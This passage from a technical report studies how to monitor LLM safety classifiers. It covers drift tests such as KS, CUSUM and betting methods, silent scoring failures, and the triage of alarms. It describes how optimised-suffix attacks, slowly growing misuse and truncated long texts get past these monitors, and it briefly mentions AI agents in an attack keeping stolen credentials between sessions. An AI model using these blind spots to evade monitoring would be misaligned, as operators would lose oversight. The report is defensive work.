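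Leong set the threshold by simulation, running the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts and recording the highest D in each. The threshold was the 97th percentile of those 50 values. It depends on the few streams with the highest values, so another 50 streams could give a noticeably different threshold.

The threshold also depends on the size of the reference. In one test with a window of 100, the threshold was 0.292 with 100 reference scores and 0.187 with 500, so a D of 0.25 would raise an alarm only with the larger reference.

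Suppose 95% of harmless prompts score below 0.1 and all the new prompts score above it. If the new prompts make up 30% of traffic, D settles at around 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285, which is between the two thresholds. Leong's results fit this. When reworded harmful prompts gradually rose to 30% of a stream, the monitor raised an alarm in all 10 runs with the larger reference but only 4 of 10 with the smaller one.

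The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many prompts arrive between the shift and the alarm. If every prompt after the shift is of the new kind, each one that enters a window of 100 raises D by about 0.0095, so D passes 0.187 after 20 prompts and 0.292 after 31.

### The 800-run test

Leong's main test of the KS monitor covered four classifiers and five kinds of shift, with 20 random orderings of the prompts and windows of 100 and 200 scores. This makes 800 runs. In each run, 500 harmless prompts came first, followed by 300 prompts of a new kind:

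- harmful prompts that GPT-4o had reworded
- prompts rewritten in Singlish, a Singaporean variety of English
- harmful passages inside long, harmless texts
- real jailbreaks from public collections
- harmful prompts with optimised suffixes

The first 100 or 200 scores in each stream served as the reference. A run counted as a success only if the first alarm came after the shift and a separate control stream of 500 harmless prompts raised no alarm. The monitor succeeded in 694 runs, or 86.8%. In those runs, the alarm came an average of 39.7 prompts after the shift with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200. A larger window takes longer to fill with new scores, but it has less chance variation, so it can use a lower threshold, which recovers part of the delay.

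The table shows the average latency in prompts for both window sizes together, and the share of control streams that raised a false alarm.

| Classifier | Reworded | Singlish | Long texts | Public jailbreaks | Optimised suffixes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28.4 | 32.2 | 24.5 | 23.5 | 36.5 | 9.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 34.6 | 33.2 | 29.6 | 24.8 | 25.3 | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.6 | 93.9 | 47.2 | 42.4 | 27.9 | 3.0% |
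| ShieldGemma | 85.6 | 83.3 | 43.9 | 27.6 | 27.7 | 8.0% |

With reworded prompts, the monitor took more than twice as long to detect the change from Llama Guard's scores as from DeBERTa's. With optimised suffixes, which targeted DeBERTa, it took longer with DeBERTa's scores. An operator therefore can't assume that a monitor that is fast with one classifier will be fast with another, or that one kind of shift is always the hardest to detect.

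It isn't clear why some classifiers raise alarms more slowly than others. The two large guard models, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, give harmless prompts a wider spread of scores than the two small encoders do, and across these four classifiers a wider spread went with slower alarms (a correlation of 0.97). But when Leong looked at six classifiers from the DeBERTa family, the correlation was only 0.21, so the first result probably reflected some other difference between the small encoders and the large guard models.

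All 106 failures were false alarms. In 68 runs the first alarm came before the shift, in 45 the control raised an alarm, and 7 runs had both problems. The monitor raised at least one alarm in every run, but the shifts were easier to detect because the new prompts replaced the old ones completely and at once. When reworded prompts replaced the harmless ones gradually over 200 prompts, the average latency for DeBERTa was 210 prompts, and the monitor missed the shift in one run in ten.

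The false-alarm rates of 2% to 9.5% apply to streams of only 500 prompts. A service that receives a million prompts a day and restarts the monitor every 500 prompts would run 2,000 streams a day, so these rates would produce between 40 and 190 false alarms daily. The real rates could be somewhat higher, because one of the 50 streams used to set the threshold contained the same prompts as the controls.

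### A shift is not a loss of accuracy

In most of these runs, harmful prompts replaced harmless ones. Even a perfect classifier would give the new prompts much higher scores, which would trigger the monitor's alarm. The test therefore measured how quickly the monitor detects a change in scores, not whether it can detect a loss of accuracy.

Leong's program cut every prompt to its first 1,000 characters, so in 200 of the 300 long texts the classifiers received only the harmless part. The monitor still raised alarms, because these texts scored differently from the short prompts in the reference. On a real service, a new feature that lets users paste in documents could cause similar alarms.

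Accuracy can also fall without triggering an alarm. Suppose people begin using an innocent word as a code name for a drug. Prompts containing that word may still get low scores, although many are now harmful requests. If so, the pattern of scores stays the same, and a monitor that uses only scores can't detect the change.

### Adding up small deviations

The KS monitor is poor at detecting a small but steady stream of harmful prompts. If only 4% of prompts are of the new kind, D rises by about 0.04, well below either threshold. Waiting longer hardly helps, because each new score replaces an old one in the window.

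CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), a method from the 1950s, has no window. It keeps a running total, S, and updates it after every prompt:

S_new = max(0, S_old + z − k)

Here z is how many standard deviations the prompt's score is above the average for harmless traffic, and k is a small allowance that stops the total from growing by chance. The total can't fall below zero. The alarm goes off when the total passes a threshold, which the operator again sets using harmless streams.

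Suppose harmless scores average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and k is 0.5. A harmless prompt with a score of 0.02 has a z of 0, so it lowers the total by 0.5. A harmful prompt with a score of 0.92 has a z of 18, so it raises the total by 17.5. If 4% of prompts are like the harmful one, the total grows by 0.22 per prompt on average. At 12% it grows by 1.66 per prompt, more than seven times as fast. Below about 3%, the total tends to fall back to zero. A smaller k would lower this limit but would require a higher threshold to prevent false alarms.

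Leong compared the methods in a simulation with DeBERTa as the classifier. Reworded harmful prompts made up a constant share of a stream of 5,000 prompts. EWMA, the third method in the table, is a running average that gives scores less weight as they get older.

| Method | Smallest share detected in at least 80% of streams | Latency at that share | Latency when 12% of prompts are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
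| KS, window of 100 | 20% | 365 prompts | 1,421 prompts |
| CUSUM | 4% | 931 prompts | 88 prompts |
| EWMA | 4% | 917 prompts | 97 prompts |

When 12% of prompts were harmful, the KS monitor detected the change in only 55% of streams, while CUSUM detected it in all of them. The smallest share Leong tested was 4%, so CUSUM may detect even smaller shares. But at 4%, about 37 harmful prompts would arrive before the alarm.

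The simulation probably overstates how well all three methods would work on a real service. The harmful scores came from an artificial distribution based on DeBERTa's averages, and each method began exactly when the shift did. In practice, CUSUM would have been running for days before the shift, with many chances to raise a false alarm. The comparison between methods is also slightly uneven, because the false-alarm rates were 8% for KS, 6% for CUSUM and 4% for EWMA.

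An operator can run several tests at once. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), which studies language models that choose from a list of options, uses CUSUM, a windowed KS test and a third test that needs no scores. The third test counts how often the model chose each option in a window of 50 decisions and compares the counts with the usual frequencies. The equivalent for a safety classifier would be to monitor the share of prompts it labels harmful. *SHIFT-JEV* also sets its alarm levels by simulation, with at most 5% of unchanged streams raising a false alarm.

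### False alarms on varied traffic

The harmless prompts in the 800-run test came from a single dataset, WildGuardMix. Real traffic is more varied, so Leong collected 3,768 harmless prompts from several sources, including conversations, computer code and creative writing, and scored them with DeBERTa. With a threshold set on WildGuardMix, the KS monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. The new prompts' scores differed from the reference, and the KS test responds to any difference, whether or not harmful prompts caused it.

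Creative writing was the main cause. DeBERTa scored 62% of the creative prompts above 0.5, perhaps because stories often involve violence or crime. Leong removed these high-scoring prompts before the test, but the remaining creative prompts still had a different pattern of scores. A real service would also receive the removed prompts, so the increase there could be even larger.

Setting the threshold again on a representative sample of the mixed traffic reduced the false-alarm rate to 2.6%. This is the study's most useful practical result, because a service needs only a sample of its own harmless traffic and a repeat of the simulation to do the same. But a threshold high enough to allow for variety in harmless traffic will usually miss smaller shifts.

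Two runs of what was meant to be the same experiment gave conflicting results for CUSUM on mixed traffic. Its false-alarm rate rose to nearly 100% in one run, but only from 6.1% to 6.6% in the other. Leong could not reconcile the two results and makes no claim about how well CUSUM works on mixed traffic. A high false-alarm rate is plausible, because a harmless story with a score of 0.4 adds to CUSUM's running total in the same way as a harmful prompt. An operator who wants CUSUM's sensitivity to small shifts therefore has to test it on the service's own traffic first.

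Harmless traffic also changes over time, for example when a school term begins and more students use a chatbot for homework. For long deployments, Leong recommends a rolling reference, which the operator updates with recent scores. This should reduce false alarms from slow, harmless changes. However, if misuse grows slowly enough, its scores could become part of the reference and stop standing out.

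Prompts from one conversation also tend to be similar. One user who spends an hour writing a crime novel could fill much of a 100-score window. Leong suggests sampling from separate sessions, which may reduce this problem.

### Attacks that make scores look normal

A monitor that reads the primary classifier's scores can't detect attacks that make those scores look harmless. Leong tested this using 22 harmful prompts with optimised suffixes that had fooled DeBERTa. DeBERTa scored them at about 0.01, much like ordinary harmless prompts. The KS monitor on DeBERTa's scores missed the attack in 38 of 40 runs.

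In the 800-run test, the same monitor had raised alarms when prompts with optimised suffixes arrived. Presumably many of those suffixes had failed to lower DeBERTa's high scores for the prompts. The monitor is therefore better at detecting failed attacks than successful ones, as with the refusals described earlier.

Monitoring a second classifier's scores can help. Llama Guard gave the same 22 prompts an average score of 0.78, compared with 0.05 for harmless prompts, but a KS monitor on its scores raised an alarm in only 14 of the 40 runs. Neither 38 out of 40 nor 14 out of 40 is a reliable estimate of a general rate, because the runs reused the same 22 prompts in different orders and the 1,000-character limit had removed the suffix from 4 of them. For attacks of this kind, comparing the two classifiers' scores on each prompt is more promising, because one large difference can raise an alarm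 before many similar prompts arrive.

Another option is to monitor the classifier's internal states, since two sets of prompts may have similar scores but different internal states. Leong tried this with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the difference between two sets of points. In a smaller test, it detected all 120 shifts, with false-alarm rates between 0% and 10% depending on the classifier. But the method requires access to the internal states, and Leong did not separately examine attacks that leave the scores looking normal.

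### Abstaining after an alarm

Once a monitor has raised an alarm, the classifier's usual error rates may no longer apply. *Conformal prediction* is one way to adjust for this. It uses labelled examples to give each prompt a set of possible labels that should include the correct one a chosen share of the time, here 90%. The classifier abstains unless the set contains exactly one label. The 90% holds only if new prompts resemble the labelled examples, so Leong tried giving more weight to the examples most like the new traffic, using a simple model to estimate the weights from the classifier's internal states. For three of the four classifiers, this model separated the labelled examples from the new prompts perfectly and gave every example the lowest weight allowed. Because the weights were all equal, the adjustment did almost nothing, and no error message appeared. It worked better with DeBERTa,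 raising the share of reworded prompts whose set included the correct label from 39.5% to 78.5%, still short of 90%. Compressing the internal states to 32 numbers helped two of the other classifiers when the new prompts were public jailbreaks; for Llama Guard, the share rose from 55.5% to 88.5%. These percentages are rough guides, because the labelled examples were all harmless and the new prompts were all harmful.

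### Using labels to find the cause

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that uses each new example's correct label as well as the model's prediction. It can therefore respond to growing errors, which a monitor of scores alone cannot do, and can ignore some harmless shifts.

The method measures how badly the model's prediction fits the correct label. It then calculates a *p-value*, roughly the share of earlier examples with an error at least as large. The p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 if nothing has changed, but small ones become more common if the model is getting worse.

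WATCH combines the p-values through a series of imaginary bets. A bettor starts with 1 unit of money, and each new p-value multiplies it by:

1 + ε(p − 0.5)

The bettor chooses ε before seeing p. Setting ε to −1 is a bet on small p-values, 1 is a bet on large ones, and 0 is no bet. With ε at −1, a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the money by 1.45, and a p-value of 0.95 multiplies it by 0.55. When nothing has changed, no strategy makes a profit on average, and the chance that the bettor's money ever grows to c times the starting amount is at most 1/c. An alarm set at 100 times the starting amount therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off if nothing has changed. The KS monitor has no such guarantee, and its chance of a false alarm grows the longer it runs. If every p-value were 0.05, a bettor who always set ε to −1 would reach 100 times the starting amount after 13 examples. The actual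 method spreads its money over several strategies.

A second monitor looks only at the inputs. When it detects a change, the main monitor begins to give more weight to earlier examples that resemble the new inputs. The two monitors together suggest a cause:

| Input monitor | Main monitor | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a change | No alarm | A mild change in the inputs, which the method has adjusted for |
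| Detects a change | Alarm | Inputs too different from the earlier ones to adjust for |
| No change | Alarm | Similar inputs now have different correct labels |

In the earlier example, where an innocent word becomes a code name for a drug, the prompts look the same but their correct labels have changed. Only the main monitor would raise an alarm.

Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on tables of medical spending, bicycle hire and superconductor data, and on small images. When the correct answers changed, WATCH needed an average of 116 to 190 examples to raise an alarm on the three tables, while a method that tracks the model's errors directly needed 537 to 803. When the medical data shifted without making the predictions less reliable, the ordinary betting method raised an unnecessary alarm and WATCH did not. The latest version of the paper corrects the main theorem, which had left out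 a necessary assumption, but the researchers say this doesn't affect the experiments.

For a canary, the main obstacle is the need for labels. If reviewers label 100 randomly chosen prompts a day, a delay of 116 to 190 examples takes between one and two days, compared with minutes for a KS monitor on a busy service. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations Under Unknown Shift* also uses a betting method, to test whether a model's risk has exceeded a set limit.

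Prinster and colleagues leave large language models and AI agents to future work. WATCH adjusts for mild shifts by estimating weights in much the same way as the adjustment that failed for three of Leong's classifiers, so it could have the same problem with a language model's internal states.

Leong also tested a betting method that needs only harm scores, not new labels. It raised false alarms on at most 1% of harmless streams for all four classifiers, without a separate threshold for each. With those settings, it detected every shift for the two encoders but only 57% to 77% for Llama Guard and ShieldGemma.

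## Scoring failures that raise no error

A canary can stop working without an attack or a change in traffic. The program around it still records a number for every prompt, but the number no longer depends on whether the prompt is harmful. This can happen when the canary's reply contains no score, only part of the prompt reaches the canary, or an update changes the internal states the canary reads.

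### Empty replies from reasoning models

Reasoning models reason in hidden text before they write a visible answer, and in Leong's tests this hidden text counted towards the operator's limit on reply length. A score such as 0.9 takes only a few tokens, so an operator might set the limit at 16 tokens to save money. The model can then use all 16 on reasoning and return an empty string with no error message.

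Leong asked three reasoning models, o3, o4-mini and gemini-2.5-pro, to score 50 harmless and 50 harmful prompts. With a limit of 16 tokens, each model returned 0 valid scores out of 100 because it had no tokens left for an answer. With a limit of 500, o3 and o4-mini each returned 100 valid scores and gemini-2.5-pro returned 99, and the scores separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly.

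Leong also tested o3 with limits from 10 to 300 tokens. The share of replies with a valid score roughly follows a logistic curve:

share valid = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(T − T50)))

Here T is the limit, T50 is the limit at which half the replies contain a valid score, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. The share of valid replies reaches 90% when k(T − T50) equals the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2, so T = T50 + 2.2/k.

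| Prompts | T50 | k | Limit for 90% valid replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple and harmless | 46 tokens | 0.173 | 46 + 12.7 ≈ 59 tokens |
| Harmful, with optimised suffixes | 117 tokens | 0.047 | 117 + 46.8 ≈ 164 tokens |

The curves show that, at a limit of 60 tokens, the canary gives valid replies to 92% of the harmless prompts but only 6% of the attacked ones. An operator who tested this limit on everyday questions would think it was high enough, but the canary would give invalid replies to nearly all the prompts it was supposed to catch.

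Even 164 tokens leaves little margin. At 175 tokens, o3 returned a valid score for only 80% of the attacked prompts, though such figures are rough with only 20 prompts at each limit. The curves apply only to o3 at its low reasoning setting, with one scoring instruction. The two groups of prompts differed in length, harmfulness and whether they had suffixes, so it isn't clear which difference made o3 use more tokens. If length was the main cause, long harmless documents would produce empty replies too.

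Some tasks need far higher limits. *The Copy Ceiling* (2026) describes a reasoning model that received extra background material with each question. With a limit of 1,536 tokens, 36% to 50% of its replies were empty, depending on the material. With 4,096 tokens and one retry at 8,192, the share fell to 1.8% to 5.4%. An operator therefore has to find the right limit by testing on the service's own prompts.

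### Default scores

Leong's program recorded each empty reply as a score of 1.0. In an early screening with a 16-token limit, 12 of 31 models therefore seemed to rate every prompt as extremely harmful. Leong at first suspected that their safety training had made them overcautious. When Leong re-ran nine of the 12 with a limit of at least 200 tokens, their average score for harmless prompts was 0.0.

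A default of 0 would have hidden the problem instead. Suppose a service uses o3 as a canary with a 60-token limit and receives 10,000 prompts, 100 of which are harmful and carry optimised suffixes. Based on the curves above, about 94 of the harmful prompts and 810 of the harmless ones would get no score.

| What the program does with an empty reply | 94 harmful prompts | 810 harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
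| Records 0 | No alarm | No alarm |
| Records 1 | Alarm | False alarm |
| Records "no score" and tries again | Second chance of a score | Second chance of a score |

With a 16-token limit, a default score of 0 would let all 10,000 prompts past the canary, while a default of 1 would flag them all. Reviewers would soon notice so many alarms, but they might never notice the problem with a default of 0 because it would raise none.

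The scores may not reveal the fault either. In Leong's tests of general-purpose models as canaries, 15 of the 19 models with usable scores gave all 20 harmless test prompts exactly 0.0. A long run of default zeros would look just like such a model's scores on ordinary traffic, so a monitor for traffic shifts would probably miss the fault.

Raising the token limit doesn't always help. In the re-run with at least 200 tokens, gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini returned no valid score for any of the 10 attacked prompts, and o4-mini returned none for 6 of them. Leong suggests that an empty reply could serve as a warning for models that return one only on harmful prompts, but did not test this. It would work badly with gpt-5-nano, which returned no score for 19 of 20 harmless prompts.

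A parser can also extract the wrong number. Leong's results included harm scores of 5.0 and 1945.0 for two harmless prompts. The analysis reduced both scores to 1.0 and counted the prompts as false alarms. A program can reject numbers outside the range 0 to 1, but this won't catch a wrong number within that range.

Researchers who use language models as judges have run into the same problem and found several ways to handle it:

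- *R³-Bench* (2026) records missing, malformed and unparsable answers as separate outcomes.
- *CaseScope* (2026) closes unfinished reasoning with an instruction to answer now, then allows up to 512 more tokens.
- *Beyond the greenwash* (2026) lets the model finish reasoning, then uses another call to extract its answer in a fixed format. Tight limits had left about 95% of replies from two reasoning models unreadable, and this method produced usable answers at least 96% of the time.

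The last two methods cost more and take longer, which matters for a canary that has to finish before the main model answers.

Missing scores also distort a canary's measured detection rate. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), a study of judges for mathematical solutions, calculates its results twice, once counting unfinished judgments against the solution and once counting them in its favour. An operator can do the same for a canary. If the canary flags 70 of 100 harmful test prompts, gives 10 a low score and returns nothing for 20, its detection rate lies between 70% and 90%. Reporting only 70% would hide that 20 of the 30 misses had no score, which a higher token limit might fix.

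### Text that never reaches the classifier

A program may truncate long prompts before sending them to the canary, to save money or to stay within the canary's input limit. The canary then returns a valid score for the part it received, so counting empty replies does not detect the truncation. The main model may still receive the whole prompt, including the text the canary did not score.

This happened in Leong's long-text test, where the 1,000-character limit left only harmless text in 200 of the 300 examples. The full texts were 2,152 to 6,098 characters long, and the harmful passage was in the middle or at the end of those 200. In the other 100 it was at the beginning, but the limit still cut 18 of those passages short. A low score for one of the 200 would have been correct for the text the classifier received, even though the full prompt was harmful.

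Truncation can also make a classifier look better than it is. In Leong's test with 22 attacked prompts, DeBERTa scored the four whose suffixes had been truncated between 0.75 and 1.00. Those four scores raised its average from about 0.006 to 0.18, which made the attack look less effective.

An operator could split a long prompt into overlapping pieces, score each one and keep the highest score. But each piece adds another chance of a false alarm, as each additional canary does. If each piece had a 1% false-positive rate and the errors were independent, a harmless prompt split into seven pieces would raise a false alarm 6.8% of the time.

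### Confident scores from changed embeddings

Some classifiers take as input numbers that another model produces, such as an embedding of the prompt or the main model's hidden states. If the developer updates that model, the same prompt produces different numbers, but the classifier still uses the weights it learned from the old numbers.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated this with 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic. They trained a linear classifier on embeddings of the comments from two Qwen language models. They then altered the test embeddings by increasing amounts, without retraining the classifier, and measured its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

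| | Original embeddings | Altered embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.85 to 0.90 | About 0.50 |
| Average confidence | 0.85 | 0.73 |

The classifier's average confidence, meaning the probability it gives to the label it chooses, fell by only 14% while the classifier became useless. An operator who monitored only that average would see a modest dip. Yet 72% of the mistakes had a confidence above 0.8. This can happen because the sigmoid function turns a raw score far from zero, in either direction, into high confidence. For example, a toxic comment with a raw score of 2.0 has a harm score of 0.88. If the change in the embedding lowers the raw score by 4.5, to −2.5, the harm score drops to 0.08 and the classifier is 92% confident in the wrong label.

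The paper describes the change that caused the collapse as about 2% of the embedding's length, or a turn of about one degree. For random noise, the change was much larger. The researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of the embedding's 896 numbers, so the total length of the noise is about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6. The embedding has a length of 1, so the noise turns it by roughly 30 degrees.

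The paper also reports a collapse when every embedding moved in the same direction. This is hard to explain, because such a move adds nearly the same amount to every raw score and should barely change their order. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may change embeddings differently, so the experiment is better evidence that confidence is a poor way to check whether a classifier still works than that ordinary updates make classifiers fail.

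### What real updates do to probes

Tests with real updates show smaller but still serious losses. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on the hidden states of two open models, then retested them after changing the models. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered AUC by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of tests. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, caused a drop that large in 43% to 54% of tests, and in 13.75% the AUC fell below 0.70.

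Probes for harmful prompts lost less performance than probes for personal data. Across all the updates, the harmful-prompt probes had a median AUC loss of 0.024, but at a 1% false-positive rate their median detection rate fell by 10 percentage points. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered nearly all the lost performance, so the updates had mostly moved the information in the hidden states rather than erased it.

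AUC can also stay the same while the number of prompts a canary flags changes greatly, because AUC measures only the order of the scores. If a model update raises every score by the same amount, the order doesn't change, but more harmless prompts reach the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the underlying models with later public versions. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC never changed by more than 0.006.

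Updating Mistral-7B-Instruct from version 0.1 to 0.2 had the opposite effect. False alarms fell to about a twentieth of their previous rate, which an operator might welcome, but the detection rate also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%.

A canary that reads the prompt's text, such as Llama Guard, doesn't use the main model's hidden states, so updating the main model doesn't change the canary's scores. The scores can still change when the canary's developer updates it. If the operator rents the canary over the internet, the developer may do this without the operator's involvement.

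### Health checks

These failures suggest several checks, but researchers have tested only some of them.

| Check | What it can reveal | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Count invalid replies separately from scores | Empty or unreadable replies | Common in research evaluations; its use as an alarm on a live canary is an inference |
| Log the prompt's length before and after any cut | Truncation | Inference from Leong's long texts |
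| Send known test prompts at regular intervals | Default scores, truncation and unannounced updates | Inference |
| Re-score stored harmless prompts after an update | A changed false-positive rate | Tested on probes by Shire and Kim |
| Re-test with labelled harmful prompts after an update | A lower detection rate | Duan's and Shire and Kim's results show the need for probes; for canaries that read text, an inference |

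Shire and Kim's check scores the same harmless prompts before and after an update. It estimates the false-positive rate from the average and standard deviation of the scores, assuming they follow a bell curve. Suppose the threshold is a raw score of −0.5. If harmless prompts average −4.0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, about 1% of them reach the threshold. If an update changes the average to −3.2 and the standard deviation to 1.6, about 4.6% do. The check raises an alarm when the estimated rate has at least doubled or halved.

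This check flagged 91.8% of the cases in which the real rate had changed that much, and raised no alarm in 89.8% of the others. A check based on AUC flagged only 1.9% of the damaging changes. A KS test on the same scores caught more of them than the bell-curve estimate, but it also raised an alarm in nearly half the cases without such a change.

The repair can be simple. When Shire and Kim reset the threshold using the stored harmless prompts, the false-positive rate returned to its target in all nine tests of their first group, without any new labels. Duan instead mapped the new hidden states back to the old form, which repaired all 111 damaged probes as judged by AUC. But when Shire and Kim tried one kind of mapping, the false-positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests. An operator who uses such a mapping should therefore reset the threshold after applying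 it.

The regular test set needs stored harmful prompts as well as harmless ones, to check that the canary still recognises harmful prompts. It should include harmful prompts with suffixes and long texts with a harmful passage at the end, since testing only short, simple prompts would have missed most of Leong's failures. The test prompts have to go through the same program as users' prompts, because sending them directly to the classifier would bypass the code that cuts the text or inserts a default score.

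The number of test prompts an operator needs depends on how small a fault they want to find. If a fault affects a share s of prompts like those in the test set, the chance that none of n independent test prompts is affected is (1 − s)^n. With three test prompts, the operator would miss a fault that affects 94% of attacked prompts in only about one round in 5,000. For a fault that affects 10%, the operator needs 29 prompts to have a 95% chance of finding it in one round.

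## From an alarm to a response

In the earlier payroll example, the canary raised an alarm but the prompt still went to the main model. The alarm goes into a log, and a program or a person then has to decide whether the alarm is correct and, if so, what to do about the request, the account that sent it and the classifier that missed it.

### What to log

A useful log entry contains the time, both scores, the thresholds, the versions of the classifiers and an identifier for the account. Anthropic can run several classifiers at once, each for a different kind of harm. In that case, the entry also has to name the classifier that raised the alarm.

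The entry should also record how the main model responded. If it refused, the alarm may be correct, but there is no harmful answer to deal with. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) uses graders to check whether a model's answer gave harmful help. One of them, from the HarmBench test suite, doesn't count an answer as harmful help if it is vague, very short, or only discusses the harmful behaviour. An operator could run a similar grader on every flagged exchange and give refused requests a lower priority.

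Whether to store the text of prompts is a harder decision. If the log omits the text, as Cloudflare's does, a reviewer often can't tell whether an alarm was right. But storing it leaves the operator holding a collection of private conversations, most of them probably harmless. One compromise is to keep the text only for flagged prompts and delete it once a reviewer has cleared them.

### Leong's response table

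Leong proposes a table that combines the primary classifier's score, the canary's score and an alarm from the monitor that tracks changes in traffic.

| Traffic alarm | Primary's score | Canary's score | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.5 or above | 0.5 or above | Log only; the primary blocks as usual |
| Yes | 0.5 or above | 0.5 or above | Investigate the shift and label a sample |
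| No | Below 0.5 | 0.99 or above | Escalate as a suspected targeted attack |
| No | Below 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.99 | Human review |
| No | Below 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Follow the primary's decision |
| Yes | Below 0.5 | 0.5 or above | Block or escalate as a high-confidence attack |
| Any | Any | The canary refuses to score the prompt | Flag as high-risk and log separately |

The payroll prompt, with scores of 0.04 and 0.91, would go to human review. If the traffic monitor had also raised an alarm that afternoon, the prompt would count as a high-confidence attack.

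Leong calls these rules "triage heuristics, not validated security boundaries". The division at 0.99 comes from experiments that measured the canary's score on each prompt before it was attacked. A live service receives only the attacked version, so Leong says the rows that use this division need separate validation. The average score for attacked prompts also ranged from 0.44 to 0.91 across 19 general-purpose language models used as canaries, so a cut-off of 0.99 would be much stricter for some of them than for others.

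The row that recommends blocking is the riskiest for ordinary users. If an operator blocks flagged prompts during a traffic alarm, every false alarm from the canary becomes a refusal. Traffic alarms can have harmless causes, so it would be safer to find the cause before using one as evidence against individual prompts.

The table also leaves out some combinations. It has no row for a traffic alarm when both scores are low, which could happen if both classifiers miss a new kind of misuse. It also has no row for a high primary score and a low canary score, which could mean that the primary has blocked something harmless. In both cases, it would be sensible to label a random sample of the prompts. An empty reply from the canary needs its own row too, because it may mean only that the canary ran out of tokens, whereas a refusal is a response to the prompt.

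### Why most alarms are false

In the earlier example of gpt-4o-mini as a canary, only about 1% of the alarms were real, because harmful prompts were so rare. The share of alarms that are true is:

precision = h·d / (h·d + (1 − h)·r)

Here h is the share of prompts that are harmful, d is the detection rate and r is the false-positive rate. The table shows results for different numbers of harmful prompts at gpt-4o-mini's rates, d = 83.7% and r = 0.7%, on the assumption that all the harmful prompts got past the primary classifier.

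| Harmful prompts per million | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84 | 6,999 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 837 | 6,993 | 10.7% |
| 10,000 | 8,370 | 6,930 | 54.7% |

If 100 of a day's million prompts were harmful, reviewers would read about 84 false alarms for each true one. At two minutes per alarm, the day's 7,083 alarms would take 236 hours to review, or about 30 people working eight-hour days. The actual workload could be twice as high, because 7 false positives among 1,000 harmless prompts is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to 1.44%.

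For half the alarms to be true at this level of misuse, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008%, or one harmless prompt in 12,000. A test with 1,000 harmless prompts can't show that a canary's rate is that low. In Leong's test, gpt-4.1 and claude-haiku-4-5 raised no false alarms, but their actual false-positive rates could be as high as 0.37%, which would mean 3,700 false alarms a day.

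### Reducing the number of alarms

A second check can remove most of the false alarms before anyone reads them. Suppose it passes on 90% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones, as in the earlier cascade example. Of the 7,083 alarms, reviewers would then receive about 75 true ones and 140 false ones. They could read all 215 in about seven hours, but the second check would have discarded 8 of the 84 attacks.

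The check can also use information that the canary didn't have. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) compares two kinds of monitors, both language models that rate how malicious an AI assistant's actions are. One kind receives a single message from the assistant, and the other receives the whole conversation up to that point. A monitor with the whole conversation can use earlier steps, which matters when each step looks harmless by itself.

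A *priority score* determines which alarms people read first, and it should reflect both the severity and the likelihood of the possible harm. For example, a 5% chance that somebody is getting help with a biological weapon deserves attention before a 60% chance that somebody is writing insults. If reviewers have time for only 200 alarms a day, the order matters more than the exact threshold.

Grouping alarms by account helps because attackers tend to make repeated attempts. Suppose 50,000 users send 20 harmless prompts each, for a million in total, and each prompt has an independent 0.7% chance of causing a false alarm. About 6,550 users would get at least one false alarm, but only about 18 would get three or more. An attacker who made ten attempts would set off about eight alarms. Leong likewise recommends alerting on sustained disagreement between the classifiers.

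False alarms aren't spread evenly across accounts. A crime novelist may set off the canary regularly, and someone who sends thousands of harmless prompts will eventually set it off several times. An operator should therefore compare the number of alarms with the number of prompts from the account, and have somebody read a few of the flagged prompts before drawing a conclusion.

Attackers can also spread their work over several accounts or sessions. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, mentions an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which several AI agents divided up the tasks and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Grouping by account alone could miss much of this. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic opened to eligible business customers on 23 November 2026, instead looks for patterns across many requests. When it finds one, it creates a "Safety Case"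 that lists the kind of harm and the identifiers of the flagged conversations.

### Human review

A reviewer has to determine whether the prompt was harmful, whether the main model helped and whether the same account has done anything similar. A few simple steps can narrow down this work considerably, as they did in a review at Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every human message from the affected period for harmful biological content.

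| Step | Conversations left |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 flags conversations as high-risk | 1,197 |
| Remove those from Anthropic's own teams | 440 |
| Remove deliberate red-teaming exercises | 62 |

Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations could have had either harmless or harmful purposes. Most of the reduction came from knowing who had sent the messages, which an operator of a public chatbot usually doesn't know. The random sample was a useful precaution, since an attacker could have posed as a red-teamer, but it was small. If 5% of the red-teaming conversations had been real misuse, a sample of 30 would have missed all of it about one time in five.

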